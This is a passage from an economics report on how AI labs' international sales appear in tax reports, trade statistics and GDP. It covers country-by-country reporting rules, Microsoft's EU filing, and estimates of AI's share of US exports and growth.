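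Kimberly Clausing, one of the economists whose estimates Blouin and Robinson criticised, replied that other sources, including country-by-country reports, also point to large-scale profit shifting. But Blouin and Robinson maintain in their *Senate Hearing Statement* (2023) that accounting standards affect any data on multinationals' income by country, so changing the source does not remove the accounting problem.

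The dispute is hard to settle for thousands of companies at once, because the published totals don't show which companies own which others. A single company that publishes its report is easier to check. If the profits in all the rows add up to the profit the group reports to its shareholders, dividends have probably not been counted twice.

### The OECD's latest statistics

Tax authorities send the OECD totals with the company names removed. The OECD published the latest release, which covers 2023, in July 2026 and announced it in *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026). It includes more than 9,400 groups headquartered in 60 jurisdictions. Another 49 jurisdictions required reports for that year but supplied no figures, five of them because they had received no reports.

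In 2023 Anthropic's revenue was $41 million, far below the threshold for filing a country-by-country report. If the publication delay stays the same, statistics from the 2026 reports will appear in mid-2029.

Even then, the labs will be hard to find in the data. The release covers 2,098 US groups with average outside revenue of $10.9 billion, or about $22.9 trillion in total. OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion would be less than 0.06% of that. The OECD has postponed its planned table by industry. It publishes counts of companies by activity, but the US figures group research and development and holding intellectual property under "other activities".

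Geographical detail depends on each country's confidentiality rules. The United States breaks down its groups' figures by 141 jurisdictions, while Ireland breaks them down only by continent and New Zealand combines all foreign countries. Comparisons over time also need care because the number of jurisdictions supplying data rose from 26 for 2016 to 60 for 2023.

The statistics are more useful as a benchmark. The OECD defines an investment hub as a jurisdiction whose stock of inward foreign direct investment exceeds 150% of its GDP. In 2023 these hubs had 25% of multinationals' foreign profits, 15% of their foreign tangible assets and 6% of their foreign employees. Related-party revenue was typically over 30% of total revenue in the hubs, compared with 20% in high-income countries and 7% in low-income ones. The OECD sees this as a possible sign of profit shifting, but some of the difference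 may come from businesses, such as data centres, that need a lot of capital and few workers.

### Public reports in the European Union

The EU directive on public reporting covers groups whose revenue exceeded €750 million in each of the last two years. *Comply, Refuse, or Defer* (Aliprandi, Cretu and Valuta, 2026) describes its reporting rules. An EU parent publishes one report for its group. If the parent is outside the EU, each medium-sized or large subsidiary and each larger branch in the EU has to publish a report on the whole group. The parent can instead publish the report itself and name one EU subsidiary or branch to file it.

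The public report gives six figures for each country: total revenue, profit before tax, tax paid, tax accrued, accumulated earnings and employees. It leaves out tangible assets and the split between related-party and unrelated-party revenue. Each EU country and each jurisdiction on the EU's tax blacklist has its own row. Jurisdictions on the EU's "grey list", which have promised reforms, need their own row only after two consecutive years on it. A company can combine all other countries, including its home country, in a single row.

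Suppose that in the four-country sale D is Ireland, B is Sweden and C is the United States. The public report shows revenue of 100 in Ireland, 60 in Sweden and 100 in "all other tax jurisdictions". A reader cannot tell that Sweden's 60 came from inside the group. If the Irish company becomes an agent, its revenue falls to 5 and the other two figures stay the same, even though the American company now sells to the customer.

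Member states may let companies withhold information for up to five years if publishing it would seriously harm their commercial position. Companies can't do this for jurisdictions on the EU lists. The Currency's *The €2bn Belfast family business keeping its Irish tax and profit figures under wraps* counted about 22 groups operating in Ireland that had published reports, only one of which, an agricultural merchant, had used an exemption to withhold figures.

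The EU's public country-by-country reporting rules generally apply to financial years beginning on or after 22 June 2024, and groups must publish each report within 12 months of the year's end. According to KPMG's *Navigating the first wave of EU public country-by-country reporting*, most groups therefore have until the end of 2026 to publish their first report, which covers 2025.

Romania started earlier, and its experience suggests that many reports will be incomplete. Aliprandi and colleagues collected 164 reports from 144 groups for 2023 and 2024. They estimated that the law covered 569 non-EU groups, of which only about 20% had published a report. Of the reports they found, 38% were incomplete; Apple's covered only Romania. The most common reason was that the parent had not given its subsidiary the group's figures, in which case the law allows the subsidiary to publish what it has and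 explain the gap.

In reports that went beyond Romania, the combined row for other countries held 71% of profits and 74% of revenue, much of it from the parents' home countries. The European Commission must review the directive by June 2027. Aliprandi and colleagues want the directive to require a separate row for the parent's country and to add tangible assets and the revenue split. Both changes would help with AI, since the best-known labs are headquartered in the United States and much of the industry's spending goes on servers.

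### Microsoft's first report

Microsoft published its first group-wide report under the directive, *Report on Corporate Income Tax Information*, on 30 June 2026. It covers the year to June 2025. The table gives selected rows, with profit per employee calculated from them.

| Row | Revenue, $ billion | Profit before tax, $ billion | Employees | Profit per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 196.0 | 47.1 | 6,654 | $7.1 million |
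| Germany | 11.7 | 0.7 | 3,471 | $0.2 million |
| France | 6.7 | 0.5 | 2,568 | $0.2 million |
| All other jurisdictions, including the US | 279.2 | 74.6 | 198,843 | $0.4 million |
| **Sum of all 33 rows in the report** | **521.7** | **123.6** | **228,195** | **$0.5 million** |

The last line totals the report's 32 named countries and one combined row. Its revenue figure is $521.7 billion, about $240 billion more than the roughly $282 billion Microsoft reported to its shareholders for the year. Most of the difference is probably sales between Microsoft's own companies. The profits add up to almost exactly the pre-tax profit in Microsoft's annual accounts, so dividends do not seem to have inflated them. The profit column is therefore much safer to use than the revenue column.

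PPC Land's *Microsoft's EU filing puts almost 40% of profit in tax-friendly Ireland* (2026) calculates that Ireland had about 38% of Microsoft's profit and under 3% of its employees. The two Irish companies described earlier, one owning rights and the other selling to customers, earned nearly all of the Irish profit, about $46.6 billion before tax. In Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, profit was between 5% and 7.3% of revenue, compared with 24% in Ireland. One would expect such low and similar margins if the companies in those five countries earn a fixed return for routine work.

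In *Context on our country-by-country tax footprint*, a blog post published with the report, Microsoft lawyer Bullwinkel cautions that a figure for one country can mislead on its own. Microsoft's tax paid in France was minus $96 million because of a refund for an earlier year, while its tax accrued there was $131 million. Apple's figures show a larger distortion in the other direction. It paid $17.1 billion of tax in Ireland, about 40% of its worldwide total, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Apple paid Ireland $17.1bn in tax last year*, attributes most of the excess to back taxes. Tax accrued is usually the better column for comparing a year's tax with that year's profit.

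Microsoft's report does not separate AI from Windows, office software or games. The list of subsidiaries helps little, because it puts Microsoft's data centre companies in Austria and the Netherlands under administrative, management or support services, a heading that also covers back offices.

Alphabet and Amazon end their financial years in December, so their EU reports for 2025 are not due until the end of 2026. Romania's rules gave reason to expect an earlier report from Amazon, but Fair Tax Mark's *Research finds US multinationals are increasingly laggards on tax transparency* found none among the first 152 filings.

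### Australia's version

Australia's law covers groups with worldwide income of at least A$1 billion and Australian-sourced income of at least A$10 million, for reporting periods starting on or after 1 July 2024. The parent must report even if it is foreign, which makes it harder for a group to blame missing figures on an uncooperative head office. The tax office can exempt a company, but only for one reporting period at a time.

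The tax office published the first 382 reports on 12 November 2026, and 181 of them came from foreign groups (Leigh and Mulino, 2026, *World-leading tax transparency puts multinational profits in the spotlight*). The reports give separate figures for Australia and 40 specified jurisdictions, and combine the rest. The 40 include Singapore, Hong Kong and Switzerland, which the EU rules require to be reported separately only if they are on an EU list (KPMG, 2026, *Public CbC implementation tracker*).

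| | Confidential OECD report | EU public report | Australian public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | €750 million | €750 million, two years running | A$1 billion, and A$10 million from Australia |
| Separate rows | Every country | EU countries and listed jurisdictions | Australia and 40 specified jurisdictions |
| Revenue split | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tangible assets | Yes | No | Yes |
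| Permitted omissions | None for commercial reasons | Up to five years | Exemptions for one period at a time |

*Australia Releases First Country-by-Country Tax Reports* (2026), by the FACT Coalition, which campaigns for corporate transparency, reports that Apple earned almost 90% of its Singapore revenue from other Apple companies. The EU version would show only the large total, without this split, so a reader might mistake Singapore for a large market. The first Australian batch also includes Microsoft. Quantrill, in *Who is dodging what and where?*, expects more data in May 2027, which could include groups that report by calendar year.

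### When OpenAI and Anthropic have to report

The thresholds depend on revenue, so a lab can be covered while it is making large losses. OpenAI's revenue was about $3.7 billion in 2024, according to press reports, and $13.07 billion in 2025. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.6 billion in 2025. Its annualised revenue was only about $1 billion at the start of that year, so its 2024 total was almost certainly below the threshold.

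| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First full year above the threshold | 2024 at the latest | 2025 |
| First confidential report | For 2025 at the latest, due by the end of 2026 | For 2026, due by the end of 2027 |
| Earliest EU public report | For 2025, due by the end of 2026 | For 2026, due by the end of 2027 |

The dates in the last row apply only if the lab has a large enough subsidiary or branch in the EU. Whether a subsidiary is large enough can depend heavily on accounting, as it did for OpenAI Ireland. Under Irish law, a company is small if it stays within two of three limits: 50 employees, €15 million of turnover and a balance sheet of €7.5 million. OpenAI Ireland had only 17 employees in 2024, but the money that other group companies owed it put it far over the balance sheet limit, so whether it counted as small depended on its turnover.

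The company filed its accounts as a small company, which implies that its turnover was within the limit. This is plausible because it counts only its own fee as revenue. It added roughly €464,000 of profit that year, before Irish tax at 12.5%. If it earned a margin of 5% to 10% on its costs, its turnover was between €5 million and €10 million. If it had booked customers' full payments as revenue, its VAT debt implies that its turnover would have been at least €100 million, too high to qualify as small.

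OpenAI Ireland's 2024 figures would not trigger publication. A company normally stops counting as small only after exceeding the size limits for two years in a row. If OpenAI Ireland exceeded them for the first time in 2025 and again in 2026, its first report would cover 2026 and be due by the end of 2027. A medium-sized subsidiary or a large branch in another EU country could make a report due sooner.

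OpenAI could also have to report in Australia for 2025 if it had at least A$10 million in Australian-sourced income. A local subsidiary that earns only a fee might not reach that threshold, even if Australian customers spend far more than A$10 million on OpenAI's services.

### Using the reports to study AI

For a company like Microsoft, these reports show where the whole group reports its profits, and AI is only part of the business. A report from OpenAI or Anthropic would be much more informative, because almost all of their revenue comes from AI. But the EU version could combine the United States with Britain, Japan and every other unlisted country outside the EU in a single row. If the American parent owns the models, that row would contain nearly all the group's profit or loss.

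Losses also make the usual comparisons harder. Suppose a lab loses 200 in the United States and its Irish subsidiary earns 2. Ireland's share of the group's profit is then minus 1%, which means very little. Looking at each country's row separately is more useful. A small profit and a few employees in the Irish row would fit a cost-plus arrangement.

The reports cannot show how much any country spends on AI. A French customer's payment to an Irish seller counts as Irish revenue, and a payment through a cloud marketplace may appear in both the cloud company's report and the lab's. The $6.7 billion of revenue in Microsoft's French row could include sales to other Microsoft companies and leave out sales from Ireland to French customers.

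Value added also can't be calculated from the report, because it gives neither pay nor depreciation. In the four-country sale, the data centre in B has revenue of 60 and no profit. Its value added would be 60 if it spent all its revenue on wages, but zero if it spent it all on electricity and other purchases. Its row would show the same revenue and profit in both cases, and only the employee count could suggest which was true.

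A compiler with legal access to the full report can still use it to check GDP and trade figures. If a lab moved ownership of its models to Ireland, the Irish row could show a jump in profit without a matching rise in staff or equipment. The compiler could then ask the lab about its contracts and royalties before treating the profit as growth in Irish production. However, the report can arrive a year after the accounting period ends, so the first GDP estimates would already be out.

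## Estimating AI trade from company accounts, surveys and usage data

Country-by-country reports show where a lab books its revenue, but not how much customers in each country spend on AI. Evidence on that spending can come from buyers and sellers, from the banks and tax offices that record the payments, and from labs' logs of where requests originate.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses | Cost of collecting it |
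|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of sellers | Sales by customer's country | Foreign sellers, which may not have to answer | Low, because there are few large sellers |
| Survey of buyers | Spending, seller and use | Households, and companies that don't reply | High |
| Payment records | Who paid whom, and when | What the payment was for | Low where banks already report |
| Value added tax returns | Customer's country and full price | Type of service | Low, but statisticians need legal access |
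| Company filings | Revenue, sometimes by region | Private companies, and AI sales inside larger businesses | Almost nothing |
| Usage data | Where people use a model | Prices, and the final users behind an API | Almost nothing if labs publish the data |

### Asking sellers

The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts wants surveys of multinationals to cover their cloud sales by country, payments between companies in the same group, licences and where they produce the service. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has tried a simpler version. Its surveys of US direct investment abroad for 2019 and 2024 asked American multinationals and their foreign subsidiaries for their sales of cloud services, the costs of providing those services, excluding pay, and the number of employees who provide them.

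These answers would give a close estimate of value added. A company with sales of 100 and non-pay costs of 55 has value added of 45, or more if the 55 includes depreciation.

Few companies answered the survey, although BEA contacted them before and during it. Some that did answer misunderstood the question. They didn't sell cloud services, but had moved their own computer systems to the cloud and reported the revenue they thought the move had generated or supported. For example, a retailer with sales of 500 that moved its stock records to the cloud might have reported 500 instead of zero. Companies could misunderstand a question about "AI revenue" in the same way. A bank that uses a model in its call centre might report the income from its calls.

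These surveys are also too infrequent to keep up with AI's growth. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, according to Rijo, and 44 times that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If BEA keeps to its five-year interval, the next survey will cover 2029. BEA's regular surveys of services trade would be a better place for a question on model access. They already have a combined item for cloud computing and data storage, so companies would only have to fill in one more line.

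Even a successful survey might produce little that BEA could publish. BEA (2025) announced in September that its services trade figures covered 237 countries and areas, up from 90, but explained that having to protect the data companies report limits the detail. If two labs made all the US sales of model access to Singapore, each could subtract its own sales from the published total to work out the other's. BEA would probably have to publish a regional figure instead.

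### Asking buyers

A statistical office that cannot survey foreign labs can ask domestic buyers what they spend with them. The Working Group's draft guidance includes a sample questionnaire for companies that use cloud services. It is meant to give compilers a first look at which companies buy which services, before they add questions to their regular surveys.

The form begins with the company's name, industry and headquarters country, followed by the types of cloud service it uses, what it uses them for and its main providers. A section on trade covers whether any providers are abroad, in which countries, and roughly how much the company spends on cross-border cloud services each year. Later questions are about licences of more than a year, payments for intellectual property and the location of data centres.

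The trade section is the only one that clearly requires an amount of money, and that amount covers all cloud services. If the insurer from earlier sections spent $13,500 on tokens and $1 million on foreign storage and email, it would report a little over $1 million. A company that bought from a foreign lab's local subsidiary would correctly answer that it bought nothing from abroad.

Three additional questions would help most with API purchases:

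1. In the past three months, how much model access did your business use through an API, in money and before tax? Include access through cloud marketplaces. Leave out per-user subscriptions, AI features included in other software, and your own sales.
2. Which companies were your contracts with, what country does each contract give as the seller's address, and how much did you spend with each?
3. Roughly what percentage of this spending went into products or services that you sell to customers abroad?

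The first question separates spending on tokens from the rest of the cloud bill, and its last instruction is meant to prevent the mistake that American companies made. The second identifies the partner economy under the draft rule for software and platforms, even if another company sends the invoice. The third would help compilers trace AI through a country's exports. The Polish firm that sells software to a German hospital would answer 30 to the first question, a US lab to the second and 100% to the third, whereas the published tables assign it the average input share of the Polish software industry.

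None of the three questions covers where the computing took place, because few customers would know. The third is the hardest to answer, and many companies would have to guess from the share of their sales that goes abroad.

The main burden is respondents' time. If a statistical office sent the questions to 20,000 businesses and each took half an hour, answering would take 10,000 hours in total, and many businesses would report zero. The office could avoid most of that work if it already knew which businesses bought API access.

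### Payment records

In some countries, banks report their customers' international payments to the compilers of the balance of payments. These reports give the amount, the payer and the country that received the money. They arrive quickly and can cover purchases too small for a survey.

Bank records don't show who supplied the service. In the four-country sale, a compiler could not tell from them whether the billing entity in D sold the model access or only collected the money for headquarters in C. The Working Group recommends correcting such records with surveys and with information from partner countries.

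Companies in the same group may also settle only the difference between what they owe each other. The debts between OpenAI Ireland and the rest of its group came to about €228 million at the end of 2024. If the group settled them with a single payment, a bank would report only the €26.3 million difference.

Prepaid credit creates a timing problem, because the balance of payments should record a service when the seller provides it. If the insurer buys $12,000 of credit in December and uses it evenly over the next year, the bank reports $12,000 in December, but the insurer imports $1,000 of services a month from January.

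Payment records are most useful for finding the right companies to survey. If they show that 600 businesses paid a known AI lab, the statistical office can send its three questions to those 600 instead of to 20,000. It would still need a separate sample of cloud companies' customers, since a payment to Amazon could be for tokens or for storage.

### Value added tax on imported services

Value added tax (VAT) returns could be a better source in Europe, because the tax on digital services is normally due in the customer's country even when the seller is abroad. Sales to consumers leave different records from sales to businesses.

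When a lab sells to consumers, it charges each one the VAT of the country where they live. It can report these sales in a single quarterly return that lists them by EU country. Suppose a lab's Irish subsidiary sells subscriptions at €20 a month before tax to 100,000 people in Germany. Its return for the quarter shows €6 million of German sales and €1.14 million of VAT, at a rate of 19%.

A business customer usually accounts for VAT itself. If the Polish software firm pays the Irish subsidiary 30, it declares the purchase, charges itself 6.9 in VAT at Poland's 23% rate, and normally deducts the same 6.9. The Irish subsidiary reports the sale to its own tax office with the Polish firm's VAT number, so compilers in Ireland and Poland could compare the two records. If the firm bought directly from the United States, only the Polish declaration would exist, and it might combine the 30 with other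 foreign services.

VAT applies to the full price even when the seller's accounts show only a fee, so OpenAI Ireland's unpaid VAT gave some idea of its customers' spending.

The returns don't show what the customer bought. This hardly matters for a subsidiary that sells only AI, but Microsoft's returns would mix model access with office software and games. When someone subscribes through a phone's app store, EU rules generally treat the store as the seller, so the sale appears on Apple's or Google's return.

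Buyers may also misreport foreign purchases on their VAT returns. A business that deducts all its VAT owes the same amount whether or not it declares a foreign purchase correctly. Hospitals, banks and insurers often can't deduct the tax in full, which gives them a reason to leave purchases out. Tax offices check for such omissions, but probably not when they involve only a few thousand euros of tokens.

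VAT data would cost little to collect because companies already file the returns, but a statistical office needs legal permission to use individual sellers' returns. The United States has no VAT, so American statisticians have no equivalent record.

### Anthropic's sales outside the United States

Anthropic earned about a third of its 2025 revenue outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a press report on the company's draft share filing. Its total revenue that year was $4.585 billion, so foreign sales were about $1.5 billion.

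Carpinelli and colleagues found that US exports of computer services ran at an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic's revenue in that quarter was $1,382 million. If a third of that came from abroad, its foreign sales ran at about $1.8 billion a year, or 2.2% of the official export figure.

Anthropic could account for a larger share of the growth in exports than of their level. The official figure rose by about $8 billion over the year, while Anthropic's total revenue for 2024 was $386 million. Its foreign sales could therefore account for about a fifth of the increase, if official statistics recorded them all as computer services. The $82 billion figure may have changed since, because BEA's *2026 Annual Update of the U.S. International Economic Accounts* (2026) added new source data for 2021 onwards.

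FRED's *Current receipts from the rest of the world* allows a more recent comparison, with exports of all US services, including travel and finance. The table assumes that a third of Anthropic's revenue was foreign in every quarter.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue, $ billion | Estimated foreign sales, $ billion at an annual rate | US exports of all services, $ billion at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
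| Q3 2025 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1,233.2 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1,230.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1,242.0 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 15.4 | 1,256.7 |

From the third quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's estimated foreign sales rose by $13.6 billion, while exports of all services rose by $23.5 billion. If official statistics recorded those sales in full, Anthropic accounted for nearly 60% of the increase in services exports.

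That is possible if other exports grew slowly. But Anthropic's foreign share may have fallen in 2026 as American companies spent more, or the statistics may have missed some of its sales. The official figure for the second quarter dates from 30 July, which left little time to collect companies' reports.

If a third of Anthropic's sales were still foreign in the third quarter of 2026, its foreign sales would have run at $22.6 billion a year. The figure would have been $17.0 billion at a 25% share and $27.1 billion at 40%. Even the lowest of these is about a fifth of the $82 billion that the whole country exported in computer services a year earlier. Another 11% growth in those exports would have added $9 billion, while Anthropic's foreign sales rose by at least $15 billion. If the computer services series stayed on its old trend, part of Anthropic's foreign sales would almost certainly be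 either unrecorded or recorded elsewhere.

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, for several reasons:

- Anthropic counts the customer's full payment for sales through cloud partners. If a partner's foreign subsidiary is the seller, US exports should include only what that subsidiary pays American companies.
- If one of Anthropic's own foreign subsidiaries makes the sale, the US export is the subsidiary's payment to its parent. That could be nearly the whole price or a small part of it, depending on which company owns the model.
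- Companies have some choice in how they assign revenue to countries. A French bank's New York subsidiary might count as a French customer in a company filing, but it is a US resident in trade statistics.
- Compilers may record some AI sales under information services or business services.
- If compilers follow the location rule and a foreign data centre answers the request, the export belongs to the country with the data centre.
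- Annual rates depend heavily on the date when revenue is growing this fast. Sacra, an investment research company, estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $80 billion at the end of October 2026, compared with $67.8 billion for the third quarter as a whole.

Anthropic's foreign revenue also leaves out AI that American customers build into their own exports. Its five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*), or roughly $8.3 billion. If all five were American software companies with half their sales abroad, about $4.2 billion of model access would have reached foreign users through these companies' products.

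Some customers may also misstate where they are, because Anthropic does not sell to every country. Dina reports that an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue over those nine months came from customers who broke Anthropic's usage policy or terms. Hiding a location is only one way to break those rules, so the effect on the regional figures is probably smaller.

### Estimating digital trade from corporate revenue

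Researchers have also tried to estimate the trade that official statistics miss. In *Trading Bits for Atoms*, Hidalgo, Koch and colleagues (2025) describe a method they first published in *Nature Communications* in 2024. They used data on company revenues and the consumption of digital products to build a machine learning model that estimates trade between countries. The model covers 31 sectors, including downloaded games, cloud computing, online advertising and platform fees.

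They estimate that digital trade reached about $1 trillion in 2021, after growing 24.5% a year since 2016. For the United States, they estimate a surplus of about $600 billion, comparable to all of France's exports of physical goods. They put American exports of cloud computing at about $184 billion, while an official dataset they use for comparison attributes only $49.7 billion of US exports to computer services.

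Much of this gap may come from a different definition of an export. Hidalgo and colleagues get the $600 billion by assigning revenue to the country where a company has its headquarters. When Microsoft's Irish subsidiary sells cloud services to a French customer, they count the sale as an American export. Official statistics record it as an Irish export, and record an American export only for what the subsidiary buys from the United States.

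In the four-country sale, their approach counts exports of 100 from the headquarters in C and leaves out the billing entity in D and the data centre in B. The result is useful for measuring how much foreigners spend on American companies' products, but it measures American production poorly because C pays 60 of the 100 for computing in B.

The $600 billion also can't simply be added to the official US current account, because that account already includes some of the same money as service exports and records the profits of American companies' foreign subsidiaries as investment income. Suppose a US-owned company in Ireland earns 100 from France and makes a profit of 30. The current account already includes the 30 as US income. Adding the full 100 would count that profit twice and fail to subtract the subsidiary's foreign costs.

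Hidalgo and colleagues say their estimates complement the official ones. They expect generative AI to increase digital exports further, but their figures are for 2021 and 2023, when labs had sold very little API access. The method should suit labs better than most companies because their revenue comes from only a few products. Its main weakness would be the data on where people consume those products, since consumer data would miss requests that a company sends from its own software.

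### Foreign users of AI apps

Sun and Trefler (2023), in *The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation on International Trade*, measured trade in mobile apps by counting each app's users in each country. They studied the 35,575 most popular apps from 2015 to 2020. To judge how much AI an app contained, they used a large language model to match it to its developer's AI patents.

Successful developers can afford more research, so comparing apps with more and less AI would not isolate AI's effect on popularity. Sun and Trefler therefore used an instrument based on differences in the cost of developing AI. An instrument here is a factor that affects how much AI a developer uses but should not affect the app's popularity in any other way.

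They found that AI raises an app's number of foreign users by 2.67 log points on average, which is roughly a 14-fold increase (e^2.67 ≈ 14.4). The effect is half as large in countries that strongly restrict the movement of data across borders. If this means half of 2.67 log points, AI still multiplies the number of users there by about 3.8.

The results suggest that counting users can reveal trade that doesn't show up in payments, especially when apps are free. But a 14-fold rise in users does not imply a 14-fold rise in exports, because an app with 14 million free users abroad may earn less than one with 100,000 subscribers. The study also ends before labs sold large language models widely, so much of the AI it covers was probably something else, such as image recognition or recommendations.

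### Usage by country

Labs have more current information on users. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States (Malay Mail, 2025). Use per person was higher in South Korea, Australia and Singapore than in the United States.

Applying the 80% to Anthropic's 2025 revenue would give an estimate of $3.7 billion in foreign sales, more than twice the $1.5 billion implied by the filing. The two figures differ mainly because consumers provide only a small part of the revenue. Subscriptions of all kinds brought in less than 20% of it in 2025, and many consumers pay nothing.

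Combining the two shares still narrows down where Anthropic's API customers are. Suppose subscriptions were a full 20% of revenue and 80% of that money came from abroad. Foreign subscriptions would then be 16% of all revenue, and the other 17 percentage points of foreign revenue would have come from API access and other sales. Those sales made up 80% of the total, so about 22% of them would be foreign. If no subscription revenue came from abroad, the figure would be 42%. Either way, Anthropic's business customers were much more concentrated in the US than its consumers.

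Per-person usage figures are an even poorer measure of trade because they don't reflect a country's population. If people in a country of 6 million used Claude twice as much per person as Americans did, their total use would still be only about 3.5% of the American total.

API logs can show the account's country or the internet address that sent the request, but that address usually belongs to the customer's server. If the Polish software firm runs its program in a Frankfurt data centre, the lab may see requests from Germany under a Polish account. The lab cannot tell from the address or the account whether the patient in the discharge letter is in Germany or Spain.

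Usage data can misstate countries' shares of a lab's revenue even when they record users' locations correctly, because some users pay and others don't. Suppose a lab receives a million chatbot requests from each of two countries, X and Y. Subscribers make 30% of the requests from X and 5% of those from Y, and pay the same amount per request in both, while the other requests are free. An analyst who allocated the lab's revenue from these countries in proportion to total use would give each country half, although X provides 86% of it. Labs could prevent this error by publishing paid and free use separately, with API use in a third category. Between surveys, a statistical office could then use the paid figures to divide a lab's known foreign revenue among countries.

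## Judging claims about AI-driven growth and its concentration

The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth (Fortune, 2025). Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment contributed only about 20% of GDP growth over the first nine months of 2025.

### Why the two shares differ

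The main reason is that much of the equipment in American data centres is imported, so buying it raises US investment but not US GDP.

Furman's 92% includes imports. The World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* (2025) also includes them in its estimate that data centres and related spending provided 80% of the rise in private domestic demand in that half-year. Both figures reasonably describe what Americans bought, but not what they produced. Carpinelli and colleagues, by contrast, subtracted technology imports.

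| 2025 | GDP growth, annual rate | Points from technology investment, net of imports | Points from consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | −0.6% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Q2 | 3.8% | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Q3 | 4.3% | 0.2 | 2.4 |

In the first quarter, technology investment would have contributed more than 1 percentage point to growth before subtracting imports. Based on the rounded figures for all three quarters combined, technology accounted for about 15% of growth, a little less than the reported 20%, and consumers accounted for 60%.

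Technology investment's share of growth also depends on how fast other spending grows. US growth averaged only 1.6% in the first half of 2025. If more growth in other spending had raised that rate to 3.2%, the same technology investment would have accounted for 46% of growth instead of 92%.

A share of growth also doesn't show what would have happened without the investment. Furman thought that interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower without the AI boom, and that growth elsewhere might have made up about half of the loss.

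Carpinelli and colleagues also calculated growth from value added by industry, which includes sales of computing as well as investment. By this measure, technology industries provided about 40% of growth in the first half of 2025. AI's share was probably smaller, because those industries do much besides AI.

### Estimates for 2026

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), three Federal Reserve economists, Soto, Thieu and Allen, used public data to build a rough quarterly measure of AI's contribution to growth. The table adds up the components in the Federal Reserve's data file for the paper, in percentage points of annualised growth.

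| Quarter | Software | Data centre buildings and power | Computers | Net exports of computers and parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.49 | −0.49 | 0.50 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.38 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| Q3 2025 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| Q4 2025 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.57 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| Q1 2026 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.59 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

The economy grew at a 2.1% rate in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), so the 0.73 points were about a third of growth. But the measure includes all software and all computers. The same components contributed an average of 0.34 points a quarter in 2022, almost all of it before ChatGPT's launch, compared with an average of 0.56 in the table. The AI boom may therefore explain only about 0.2 points, unless ordinary software spending has slowed since 2022.

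Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy, to estimate how large the economy would be without the data centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, which leaves 0.3% of GDP for American producers. The model's estimate of the boost to GDP, after allowing for higher interest rates and other effects, was also about 0.3%. Including the stock market boom, which encourages people to spend more, raised the estimate to 0.6%.

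These effects are on the level of GDP, not its annual growth rate. The boom began in mid-2024, so a 0.3% effect adds less than 0.15 percentage points to growth a year. The Federal Reserve data give a similar result when software is excluded, with the other components adding about 0.26% to GDP over the five quarters in the table. Furman's estimate is sensitive to the import share. With a 90% share, 0.13% of GDP would go directly to American producers, compared with 0.65% at a 50% share. The estimate also leaves out any productivity gains from AI.

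US GDP grew at a 4.3% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, the latest quarter available, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), which raised the first estimate by 0.9 percentage points. Investment and consumer spending increased, while exports fell. Investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). By that measure, the AI buildout's direct net contribution to growth, excluding construction, was close to zero.

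Selective accounting can produce much larger numbers in either direction. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports an estimate by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that AI-related investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth. Analysts quoted in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) calculated that imports of AI equipment had taken about 1.5 points off growth in the third quarter. But a server that a company imports and installs also counts as investment, so the import by itself does not reduce GDP. Assessing either number therefore requires counting both the investment and the imports.

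British GDP rose by 0.7% in the third quarter, and the ONS's chief economist linked strong growth in computer programming to AI businesses, according to Xinhua's *UK GDP up 0.7 pct in Q3* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK GDP Growth Reaches 0.7% as Computer Programming Output Rises* (2026) reports that computer programming grew by 4.4%, but that the ONS could not isolate the effect of AI and cloud computing on companies' turnover. In the second quarter, the wider information and communications sector had provided almost half of British growth, according to Bruce's *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy's performance*.

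Turnover can overstate a company's growth when its spending on foreign AI is rising. Suppose a British software firm's sales rise from 100 to 104.4 while its spending on a US lab's API rises from 10 to 14.4. Its value added stays at 90. Early GDP estimates often assume that value added moves in line with turnover, and an estimate made that way would show growth of 4.4%. Statisticians can correct this once they have data on what the firm bought.

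### Building, selling and using AI

AI can raise GDP in three ways, and cross-border API sales enter directly into only two of them.

| Source of growth | Where it appears | Effect of API sales abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Building data centres | Investment, minus imported equipment | None directly, though expected sales help to justify the building |
| Selling AI services | Exports and domestic final sales | Exports for the seller, imports for the buyer |
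| Productivity among users | Output and profits of the companies that use AI | A cost to the buyer, which gains if the AI saves or earns more than it costs |

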